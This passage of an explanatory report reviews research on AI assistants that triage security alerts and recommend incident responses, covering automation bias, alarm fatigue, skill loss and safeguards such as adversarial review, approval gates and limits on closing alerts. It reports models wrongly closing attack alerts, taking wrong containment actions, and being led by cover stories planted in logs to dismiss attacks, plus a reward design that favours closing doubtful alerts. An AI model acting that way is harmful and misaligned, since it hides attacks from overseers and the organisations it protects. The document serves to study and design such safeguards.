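Time pressure did not make the reversals more common. They occurred in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The average error in those cases was larger under pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few cases and such varied errors, chance could easily explain the difference. The evidence that the countdown increased reliance on the AI is stronger. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it fully), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Specialists with more years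 of experience relied on the AI less.

Many incident responders have heard a stronger claim, that bad AI predictions harm performance much more than good ones improve it. Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs said this at Incident Fest, an online event in 2026, according to *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026). Long credited another speaker's talk and did not name a study, but the claim closely matches the result of an experiment by Morey, Rayo and Woods at Ohio State University.

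In that experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Depending on the condition, they worked without AI, with a predicted probability of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the three researchers' article in AI Frontiers, reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than with no AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Ohio State University's own account, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), rounds these figures to 50% to 60% better and over 100% worse.

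A loss of more than 100% is possible because the researchers measured how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI, nurses rate their concern 4 points higher for emergencies than for other cases, on average. A 60% improvement would widen the difference to 6.4 points. A 100% loss would remove it, and a 120% loss would leave the nurses' concern 0.8 points higher for the other cases than for emergencies.

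The figures support Long's claim, but they compare the best predictions with the worst. A tool's overall benefit also depends on how often it is wrong. If every prediction were either as good as the best or as misleading as the worst, the tool would help on average only if more than about 64% of its predictions were good (108 / 168, using the middle of each range). A tool that is right 90% of the time is well above that threshold, though its rare failures could still be serious.

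Misleading predictions led participants to overrate some patients and underrate others. The study is therefore evidence that people defer to AI in general, rather than to alarming advice in particular. The notes made little difference, even when the data they highlighted did not support the prediction. According to Ohio State University, the prediction appeared as a solid red bar that overwhelmed everything else. A "critical" label on a security alert could have a similar effect, but most participants were students rating past cases, and none was responding to a computer incident.

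### What security staff say

Security staff worry about relying on AI too much. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewers presented five risks of language models, and participants rated over-reliance highest in almost every interview, mainly because it could let an attack through. A few participants admitted that they did not always check a model's output. One manager said that if the tool works well, people could skip one review because it is easier, and soon be skipping most reviews.

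Despite these worries, most of the practitioners wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. One member of a red team, which attacks its own organisation to test the defences, said "it's better to overreact". This is reasonable if the model only decides which alerts a person sees. But it depends on a human check that the practitioners themselves do not fully trust. They said that time pressure, heavy workloads and exhaustion led people to over-rely on models, and many false positives would make all three worse.

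They disagreed more about containment. One analyst argued that locking an account by mistake does little harm, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. A manager warned that blocking a partner's web domain or isolating a critical server would interrupt business. The manager had also seen a model repeatedly flag nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft if the model has no information about the company's routine.

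*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar caution in 892 posts on three Reddit cybersecurity forums between December 2022 and September 2025. Of 58 opinions about the reliability of language-model tools, 55 were negative, as were 41 of 47 about their ability to work without supervision. Only five posts described handing whole classes of routine tasks to a fully autonomous system. In one, a security chief reported that the system judged how severe incidents were and could then isolate machines or disable suspicious accounts by itself.

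The posters did not describe the tools as mainly alarmist. In 18 posts, practitioners praised language models for sorting out false alarms. Other posters complained about the work of checking the tools' output, including one whose team spent almost four times as much effort correcting a tool as handling incidents.

Neither study observed anyone following or rejecting advice. The interviewees had volunteered for a study about language models, and nobody could verify who wrote the Reddit posts. People may also think they check more carefully than they do.

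### What analysts did in one SOC

The university fieldwork by Banstola and colleagues provides much better evidence of behaviour. They compared the assistant's draft with the analyst's closing report for 108 tickets. The assistant called each alert benign, uncertain or malicious and recommended what to do about it. Their published counts imply these results:

| Assistant's verdict | Tickets | Analyst chose a less serious verdict | Analyst agreed | Analyst chose a more serious verdict | Analyst removed the recommended action |
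|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | – | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 8 | 22 | – | 10 |

Analysts lowered 34 verdicts and raised 2. They removed the recommended action from 34 tickets and never added one. In most of those tickets, they kept nearly all of the assistant's evidence and deleted the advice at the end. These analysts accepted the assistant's investigation without feeling bound to follow its recommendation.

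The researchers did not independently establish which alerts were real, so a disagreement does not prove that the assistant was wrong. In seven tickets, the assistant called the alert malicious and the analyst called it benign; the reverse never happened. Banstola and colleagues consider one of the seven a clear mistake and the other six judgement calls. In the mistaken one, the assistant had found a sample of malicious software in the alert's reference material and reported it as if it were on the affected computer. In four of the six judgement calls, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the analyst saw nothing left to respond to. In two tickets outside the seven, the analyst agreed that the alert was malicious but removed the recommendation because someone had already acted.

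Local knowledge explains many of the lowered verdicts. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 concerned a service that lets people reach a computer through an encrypted tunnel. The traffic looked odd, but the analysts knew that students often run such services on the university network. The assistant had no tool for checking how common these services were there.

The analysts also agreed with all 38 benign verdicts. The assistant may have been right every time, but nobody re-examined these tickets. Analysts who only lower the assistant's severity ratings would protect the SOC against overreaction but would not catch an attack that the assistant had dismissed.

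Other teams may be less sceptical than these experienced volunteers. Three people handled 100 of the 108 tickets, and management had not officially approved the assistant, so the volunteers used it at their own risk. A typical ticket was a routine alert rather than a crisis. The Meta employee who followed an agent's faulty advice worked under different conditions.

Researchers do not appear to have published a controlled trial measuring how security analysts respond to overstated severity ratings. Thurner and colleagues propose a related experiment as future work, in which senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model. The researchers would also vary whether the model gave its reasoning, its sources or its confidence. To measure overreaction, such an experiment would need to use overstated and understated ratings of the same alerts and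 record which systems the analysts chose to isolate.

### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore warnings after many false ones. Researchers distinguish two kinds of trust that people can lose in a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance means staying relaxed when it gives none.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested 138 students whose alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were true, so when 25% were true, they tended to answer about a quarter. Most of the others answered every alarm or none.

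Responding to the same percentage of alarms as are true works badly when people cannot tell which alarms are true. Suppose an assistant marks 110 alerts as critical and 10 of them are real attacks. As in the earlier example, needlessly isolating a server does 100 units of harm and missing an attack does 500. In the last row, the responder isolates a server only after finding a second sign of an attack, which appears in 80% of attacks and 8% of harmless events.

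| Response to the 110 warnings | Servers isolated needlessly | Attacks missed | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every warning | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Act on 10 warnings chosen at random | about 9 | about 9 | about 5,450 |
| Ignore every warning | 0 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Look for a second sign before acting | 8 | 2 | 1,800 |

A responder who matches the true rate by guessing does slightly worse than one who ignores the assistant completely, because the guesser misses nearly all the attacks and still takes working servers offline. The total for checking leaves out the responder's time. Checking saves 3,200 units of harm compared with ignoring the warnings, or about 29 units for each of the 110 alerts, so even spending an hour per alert would probably be worthwhile if an hour did less harm than that.

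False alarms can also make people less willing to trust an assistant when it reports no problem. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) compared automated aids that raised too many false alarms with aids that missed too many problems. False alarms reduced both compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (trusting that no alarm means no problem), while misses seemed to reduce only reliance. People using the aid prone to false alarms also performed worse overall. This is evidence against the view that an assistant should always err on the side of alarm, though in a real SOC one missed attack could do more harm than many false alarms.

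*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (Layman and Roden, 2023) found less neglect of security alerts. Participants judged simulated alarms from intrusion detection software, of which 50% were false in one group and 86% in the other. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised, but the group with more false alarms took 40% longer and had 47% lower median precision (the share of alarms judged real that were real).

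Precision may be lower only because a smaller share of the alarms was real, not because participants judged them less well. If people in both groups recognised 80% of real attacks and wrongly accepted 30% of false alarms, precision would be 73% when half of the alarms are real but 30% when 14% are. We would also expect shorter times, not longer ones, if participants had stopped paying attention. But they knew that judging alarms was their task, and people may be more likely to neglect alarms that interrupt other work.

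Professionals with good independent information can also resist the effect. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied records of air traffic control alerts for possible collisions. Almost half were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar and often spot a conflict before the alert sounds, so they can judge it on more than the alerts' track record.

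### When to expect overreaction, and when neglect

An alarmist assistant is most likely to cause overreaction while people still trust it. A new tool that has handled routine alerts well may rate an unfamiliar event as critical during a busy night shift. The responder has seen no false alarms from it, has little time to check, and has an obvious action to take. The pilots who shut down an engine after a single false message were in a similar position.

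Responders are more likely to neglect alarms when false ones are frequent and quickly recognized as false. An engineer woken three times in a week for a harmless spike in traffic learns to distrust the fourth page. The same assistant could therefore cause overreaction at first and neglect months later. Hospital software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, has had both effects. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, a warning leads a senior nurse to have a patient taken to a room immediately. According to *Transforming clinical data into wisdom*, nurses eventually tire of the warnings because so many patients who are clearly not at risk set them off.

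Acting on a false alarm can hide the fact that it was false. If a responder isolates a server because of one, no attack follows, and the team may credit the assistant with a timely warning. When responders ignore a false alarm, they soon see that nothing happened. If responders always follow an assistant's advice, it could stay alarmist for a long time before anyone noticed, unless someone investigated each case afterwards.

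Responders can also neglect alerts selectively. The university analysts learned to dismiss alerts about encrypted tunnels while still taking others seriously. This is useful if nearly all tunnels on the network belong to students, but dangerous if an intruder uses the same service, because the alert would look like the 15 that analysts had closed.

The effort needed to check a warning affects both errors. Long told the Incident Fest audience that an AI tool's "wall of text" is harder to judge during an incident than a colleague's brief remark, because people know which colleagues are usually right. This is an opinion, but it fits the experiments. A responder who cannot easily check a warning has to follow it or ignore it, and the choice will depend mostly on how previous warnings turned out.

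### Loss of practice

A responder must know what a serious incident looks like to reject a wrong severity rating. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge warned that automation could erode this kind of knowledge in the people who supervise industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to operators, who must take over when something goes wrong. But operators lose skills they rarely use, and an abnormal situation may demand more skill than normal work. Bainbridge also observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it manually, but their successors would not have that experience.

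Later evidence supports parts of this argument. In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. Incident response consists mainly of mental tasks, so the skills it requires may be more vulnerable than physical ones.

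Doctors may get out of practice within months of starting to use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

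Beginners who use an AI assistant can fail to develop a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned software developers to learn a new programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others, and had particular difficulty finding errors in code. The experiment covered one short learning session and did not measure whether established skills decline, but finding errors in code is close to what engineers do in an outage.

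There is no comparable measurement for SOC analysts, only predictions and hints. Nath and colleagues argue that supervising an AI tool requires experienced analysts, who gain that experience through the entry-level work that such tools now take over. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that SOCs could end up with a generation that cannot work without language models. Near the end of the study in the university SOC, an analyst said of the assistant, "I don't work tickets without the Companion". The same analyst found that it left more time to study each case in depth, which could strengthen some skills while others decline.

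Triage by an assistant could also distort new analysts' sense of how many alerts are real attacks. Suppose a trainee used to examine 2,000 alerts a year, 10 of them real, and an assistant now closes all but 100 while keeping the 10 attacks. The trainee now sees only 90 of the 1,990 harmless alerts. After a year, an attack rate of 1 in 10 would seem normal, although the rate on the network is still 1 in 200. The trainee may then find an exaggerated rating more believable, and would have seen far fewer of the harmless oddities that helped the university analysts reject the assistant's advice.

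It is less certain that experience protects people from bad advice. In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but Morey, Rayo and Woods concluded that experience does not reliably predict who recovers from an AI tool's mistakes. Relying less on an assistant also helps only when the assistant is wrong. An analyst who has learned to distrust every alarming rating will handle false alarms well but may dismiss a real attack.

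## What keeps an assistant's advice proportionate?

A useful safeguard reduces false alarms or missed attacks without causing many more of the other, and without delaying the response so long that the attack or outage spreads. The safeguards with the best results so far make the assistant gather more evidence before it decides, or limit what it can do on its own. Training and changes to how people see the advice have had more mixed results.

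### Independent challenge

After finding that five common designs missed many attacks in ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues built a sixth, called AIDA, to correct the faults. It divides the work among four roles:

1. The Strategist decides what evidence to look for. After at most five searches, it must commit to a verdict, cite its evidence and state its confidence.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and records each result in a log that no role can overwrite. It records an empty search differently from a failed one.
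3. The Adversary, a language model like the Strategist, reads the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict, or for specific evidence that is missing.
4. The Judge, also a language model, compares the verdict and the challenge with the evidence. It then closes the alert, escalates it or asks for another round of searches, up to three rounds in total.

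The Judge can escalate an alert only with concrete evidence of an attack. It can dismiss one only with evidence that the event was harmless or after a search thorough enough to justify closing the case.

In one example, an employee's account logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist called this an attack with 95% confidence because the logins were too close together for a person to have made them. The Adversary objected that no login had failed or come from outside the company's network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

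AIDA missed 7 of 225 attack alerts (3.1%), compared with 91 (40.4%) for the best of the five earlier designs. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, against 8.5% to 14.0% for the others, but most of the extra alerts were real attacks. Judging by the published scores, AIDA raised about 12 false alarms among the 1,022 benign alerts, compared with about 1 for the best earlier design. It took 12.7 seconds per alert, which is fast enough for triage.

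The challenge probably explains little of the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 alerts, and each time it correctly dismissed a false alarm. It never rescued an attack alert that the Strategist wanted to dismiss. Tsegai and colleagues also removed roles and repeated the test on 300 of the alerts:

| Roles | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Text processed per alert (Strategist alone = 1) |
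|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Strategist and Adversary, who decides | 3 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 2.3 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 5.5 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full team, so the gain seems to come from better investigation. AIDA ran about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, and it always found at least one record before deciding on an attack alert. The roles other than the Strategist mainly removed false alarms. The only statistically clear benefit came from having a separate Judge rather than letting the Adversary decide.

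AIDA may do worse elsewhere, because the researchers adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same staged attack they tested it on. Its seven misses in that test included one of only two alerts about the attacker gaining administrator privileges. In a second staged attack with more varied methods, it missed 1 of 20 attack alerts and raised 2 false alarms among 317 benign ones. In the missed case, the Strategist searched too narrowly and the other two roles accepted its incomplete evidence.

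The design also needs a capable model. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, AIDA missed 49 of the 54 attack alerts in the smaller test. With Gemma4 31B, it missed none but raised 31 false alarms.

### Why a second look can make decisions worse

Two of the earlier designs, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, also had the model review its decisions, but in the same context, so it reread its own investigation and reasoning. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong.

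A review improves accuracy only if more than half of its reversals are right. Self-Refine reversed 95 of its 1,247 alert decisions on review, and 16 of those reversals corrected a mistake. About 1,130 of its original decisions were right, so reversing 95 at random would have corrected about 9 mistakes. The review was therefore only slightly better than chance at finding errors. In 74 of the 95 reversals, Self-Refine had retrieved no new record, so it was mostly reinterpreting evidence it had already seen.

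AIDA's reviewers reversed far fewer decisions. They worked from a fixed claim and its evidence, without the reasoning behind it, which may explain why they did better. But AIDA also investigated more thoroughly and had different instructions, so the comparison does not prove that a separate context alone makes a review reliable.

### Fixed rules around the model

An organisation can also limit which alerts a model may close. In Canale's simulated company, Gemini 4 hid many attacks when it had full authority to close alerts. Canale then built a stricter pipeline that sends rare, severe warnings straight to analysts, along with any alert that conventional software gives a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model sees the rest and can close an alert only if it is at least 90% confident that the alert is benign.

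| Test | Detected attacks | Attacks whose fate depended on the model | Attacks the model hid | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three original runs | 127 | 25 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Three fresh runs | 128 | 23 | 4 | 5.8 |

Without the model, the analysts in the original runs would have received 17.8 false alarms a day. The model removed two-thirds of them, and it was partly luck that it didn't hide an attack. It closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks also set off another alert that stayed open. In the fresh runs, which Canale generated after fixing the design, four attacks had no other alert that stayed open.

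If the model removed about 54 false alarms in the fresh runs, as it did in the original ones, it hid one attack for about every 13 false alarms it removed. With full authority, it had hidden one for every four. This is a large improvement, but an organisation that considers a missed attack 500 times as harmful as a false alarm should still have people read every alert if it has enough staff.

The pipeline did much worse on held-out attacks, the types that Canale wrote after tuning the detection rules. In the original runs it found 14 of 81 held-out attacks (17%), compared with 113 of 128 familiar ones (88%). The detection software never raised alerts for the missed held-out attacks, so the model had not hidden them, and no rule about closing alerts could have helped detect them.

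Better detection also helped more than the limits on closing alerts. Using the same alerts and model answers, Canale found that the limits kept four attacks from being closed but added 2.5 false alarms a day. In one run with Gemini 4, 37% of all attacks reached analysts when the alerts came from simpler software, and 67% did when the software used tuned rules and linked related accounts, devices and programs. False alarms were the same in both cases.

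Fixed rules also give some protection against deception. In one test, an attacker repeatedly planted cover stories in the logs, such as a claim that the SRE team had authorised a program. Within eight tries, this led a small Gemini model to close 56% of the attacks it had not already closed by itself. With stricter limits on closing, the figure was 30%.

### Checking a plan before recommending it

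An assistant that recognises an attack can still recommend the wrong response. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a method that tests a plan before recommending it. The model proposes three possible next actions and predicts how many more actions the recovery would need after each. If the predictions agree closely, the method recommends the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise it recommends nothing and seeks feedback from an expert or a simulated copy of the network, then adds the feedback to the prompt and tries again.

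The method calculates consistency from the three predictions (T₁, T₂ and T₃) and their average (T̄):

consistency = exp[−0.3 × Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²]

It recommends an action only if the consistency of the predictions is above 0.9. Predictions of 5, 5 and 5 give a consistency of 1. Predictions of 5, 5 and 6 give about 0.82, so even a small disagreement makes it seek feedback.

On 25 recorded attacks, Hammar and colleagues' method needed an average of 12.0 actions to recover, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three larger models. The comparison is not quite fair, because the method used a model with extra training for this task and received feedback that the others did not. When the researchers removed the method's option to recommend nothing, the share of actions that brought recovery no closer rose from 2% to 6%.

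These figures are weak evidence about overreaction. The study measures recovery time in actions, not minutes, so searching a log counts the same as wiping a disk. The consistency check compares the model's predictions, not the actions, so isolating one laptop and disconnecting a whole office would count as perfectly consistent if the model predicted five further steps after each. All 25 cases were real attacks, so the study does not show whether the method would recommend doing nothing after a false alarm. The method also asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary. Each request could mean waiting for an expert during a live incident.

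### Training

Two small experiments used reinforcement learning to try to improve a model's judgement in incidents, but neither produced a reliable improvement. Both used a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which is far smaller than the leading commercial models.

Barnes trained the small model in OpenSec, the simulated break-in. After training, it took a correct containment action in 47.5% of episodes, took a wrong one in 70%, and submitted a report in only 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had taken a wrong action in 45% of episodes. Barnes gives no scores for the small model before training, so we cannot tell whether training made it better or worse. The rewards also did not penalize leaving an attack uncontained, though Barnes meant to add that penalty later.

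Canale's model first learned from 1,208 labelled alerts. Reinforcement learning then made it close more alerts about unfamiliar attacks in all six runs. It also wrongly closed more alerts about familiar attacks, with the share rising from 11% to between 14% and 34%.

The rewards may explain this. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to a person earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing if it was not. For an alert with probability p of being an attack, the average rewards are:

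- closing it: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- sending it to a person: 0.5p

Closing an alert earns a higher expected reward whenever p, the chance of an attack, is below 0.4. A model that maximised this reward would therefore close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, whereas in the earlier cost example, paging someone was justified above 0.2%. Canale could not test this explanation directly, because the trained model output 90% confidence for every answer.

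A larger penalty did not clearly help. A fivefold increase lowers the break-even point to about 15%, but two runs with this penalty still closed 43% and 70% of alerts about unfamiliar attacks. This is partly because the training method scores each answer relative to other answers about the same alert. If some answers close an attack alert and the rest send it to a person, the closing answers get the same relative score however large the penalty is.

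Reinforcement learning did help in some of Canale's tests. When the training data covered every type of attack in the test, it cut wrongful closures from 27% to 16% in a single run. Before reinforcement learning, the model in the pipeline with fixed rules hid 15 of the 25 attacks left to it, and afterwards it hid 4. When a second round of training on labelled examples replaced reinforcement learning, the model hid none but let through 10.2 false alarms a day.

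A larger model might estimate p more accurately and therefore make fewer mistakes under the same rewards, so neither experiment shows that reinforcement learning would fail with one. But the break-even point does not depend on the model's size, so a larger model would have the same incentive to close doubtful alerts. Its developers would still need to choose the rewards carefully and test it on attacks left out of its training.

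### Access and approval

The simplest way to stop an assistant from overreacting is to give it read-only access, which Beth Adele Long recommends during incidents in the discussion that Salter published. Long considered making an exception for trivial or low-risk cases, but argues that any permission powerful enough to be useful is probably dangerous too. Long says incidents are confusing enough without having to undo "a bizarre decision that was implemented at AI speed". Long would still use AI to help responders work out what is happening, find the right expert and notice who needs a break.

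Read-only access prevents direct damage but not bad advice, as the Meta case showed. It also requires a person to carry out even an obvious fix. As a compromise, Bilal and colleagues propose granting permissions in stages. An agent starts with reading, then may draft changes, and can carry them out only after passing checks it cannot bypass. These include approval, a trial on a small part of the system and a ready way to undo the change.

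Some designs require a person's approval for actions that can't be reversed. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that can end a login session by itself but needs permission to wipe data. The agent must attach an undo script to every proposal. It also tests each action on a simulated network to catch mistakes, such as isolating the only server that other computers use to find one another.

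A reversible action can still do harm, as when a hospital disconnects a server and has to work without it for an hour. The approval scheme in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) is therefore based on both how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions, allow low-risk ones and send everything else to a person for approval. Too many requests would make this review ineffective, since people start approving them by reflex.

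Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, tested a system that combines the two considerations in one score. Their system, GuardedAct, simulates each proposed repair to estimate the damage it could do to connected services (B). It then calculates

score = 1 − (B / largest B among the proposals) × (1 − r)

where r is how easily the team can undo that type of action, from 0.1 for a restart to 0.9 for reversing a configuration change. GuardedAct carries out an action automatically if the score is at least 0.6. A restart that would do as much damage as any other proposal scores 0.1 and goes to a person. One that would do a third as much damage scores 0.7 and goes ahead.

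The researchers caused faults in a test version of a social network and compared four arrangements, with 500 trials in total:

| Arrangement | Service recovered | Healthy services harmed | Actions sent to a person | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% | 59.6 seconds |
| Script with a fixed repair for each type of fault | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% | 60.0 seconds |
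| Model can choose only five types of action | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% | 52.6 seconds |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35% | 61.4 seconds |

Limiting the model to five types of action accounted for more than half of the reduction in harm. The simulation added about 8 seconds per action, but the real delay would probably be longer. Recovery took 61 seconds on average, which leaves little time for a person to review 35% of the actions, so the simulation probably didn't include a realistic wait for approval.

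A stricter threshold reduces harm but leaves more outages unrepaired. When Cai and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.9, harm fell from 12% to below 2%, recovery fell from 94% to 65%, and the share of actions sent to people rose from 5% to 80%. The formula is also flawed, because reversing a configuration change always scores at least 0.9, however much damage the simulation predicts, and a dangerous action can look safe beside an even worse one. Every trial contained a real fault, so the results do not show what GuardedAct would do to a healthy system.

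Canale's simulation gives a clearer estimate of how much human approval slows containment. The typical attack was contained in 8.9 minutes when the model's verdicts triggered containment automatically, and in 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. But the automatic system contained only 17 attacks, compared with 32 under human review, and about 2 of its 16 daily actions hit harmless activity. Human review required 76 decisions a day instead of 6. An organisation could combine the two by automating a few narrow responses to fast-moving attacks and leaving the rest to people.

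### Showing evidence before advice

Approval protects a system only if the person giving it can recognise bad advice. Recording their own judgement before they see the assistant's can help them do this. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 trainee teachers. When the advice was misleading, participants who judged first gave correct final answers 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was correct, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, so judging first made little or no difference.

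An earlier experiment found a weaker benefit. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge three criminal cases with help from a fictitious AI system that was wrong about the last one. On that case, 66% of those who had not yet seen the AI's assessment were correct, compared with 37% of those who had. But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment, only 43% gave a correct final answer. People judging without the AI were also less accurate when the AI was right, with 35% judging both of those cases correctly, compared with 63% of those who saw its assessment first.

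Yan's participants had to choose a reason as well as an answer, which may have made them less willing to abandon a correct judgement. Responders could write down a severity level and a reason before reading the assistant's verdict.

Other experiments on measures that make people think before accepting advice have also had mixed results. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though mainly among people who enjoy demanding thought. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

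An assistant could also present evidence without giving a verdict. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people decided whether a set of words contained a given theme. People who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people working without AI, even when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as those without AI. Overall accuracy did not differ, but the evidence-only version took 48.5 seconds per decision instead of 28.9. At 100 alerts a day, that would add about 33 minutes.

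*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a security assistant that also withholds its verdict. It picks out the relevant data about an alert and shows evidence for and against each type of attack. Thirteen people without SOC experience were 21% more accurate and 24% faster with it. The study was small and did not test a version that gave a verdict, so the improvement may come from the choice of data rather than from withholding the verdict. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that little research exists on how such displays affect analysts' decisions to escalate.

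### Two recommendations for one alert

Suppose that a company's payroll server starts sending a large amount of data to an unfamiliar address at night. An alarmist assistant might write:

> This is a critical SEV-1 incident. An attacker is stealing payroll data and has already sent 40 GB to an unknown server. I recommend isolating the payroll server immediately, resetting every finance employee's password and alerting the executive team.

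A proportionate recommendation could use the same logs:

> There is about a 10% chance of data theft from the payroll server; 4 of 40 similar alerts in the past year were real. Since 2:10 a.m., the server has used the backup program's account to send 40 GB of encrypted data to an address it had never contacted before. A new off-site backup would look the same, and this account often sends large encrypted files at night. Searches found no failed logins or new accounts, but the record of running programs has a gap from 1:40 to 2:20 a.m., so it is unclear what started the transfer. I recommend blocking traffic from the server to this one address and phoning the backup administrator. Payroll will keep working, and removing the block will let the backup resume. If nobody answers within 15 minutes, I recommend keeping the block and paging the incident commander. I recommend isolating the server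 if the address is missing from the backup settings, or removing the block and closing the alert if it is there.

We can check this advice with the action threshold. If a missed attack does 500 units of harm and needlessly isolating the server does 100, as before, isolation is justified only when the probability of an attack is above about 16.7%. A needless block delays a backup and does 10 units of harm, so blocking is justified above 10 / 510, or about 2%. A 10% probability therefore justifies the block but not isolation.

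The phone call can change this. Suppose the address is missing from the backup settings in 90% of thefts and 10% of legitimate transfers. If it is missing, the odds of theft rise from 1:9 to 1:1, or a probability of 50%. That justifies isolation even if the block has already prevented half the harm, which would raise the threshold to 100 / 350, or about 29%. If the address is in the settings, the probability of theft falls to about 1.2% and the team can remove the block.

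An assistant that tends to dismiss threats might have closed the alert at once because the transfer used the backup program's account. Closing it would have been right nine times out of ten, but on these figures it would do an average of 50 units of harm per alert, compared with 9 for a needless block.
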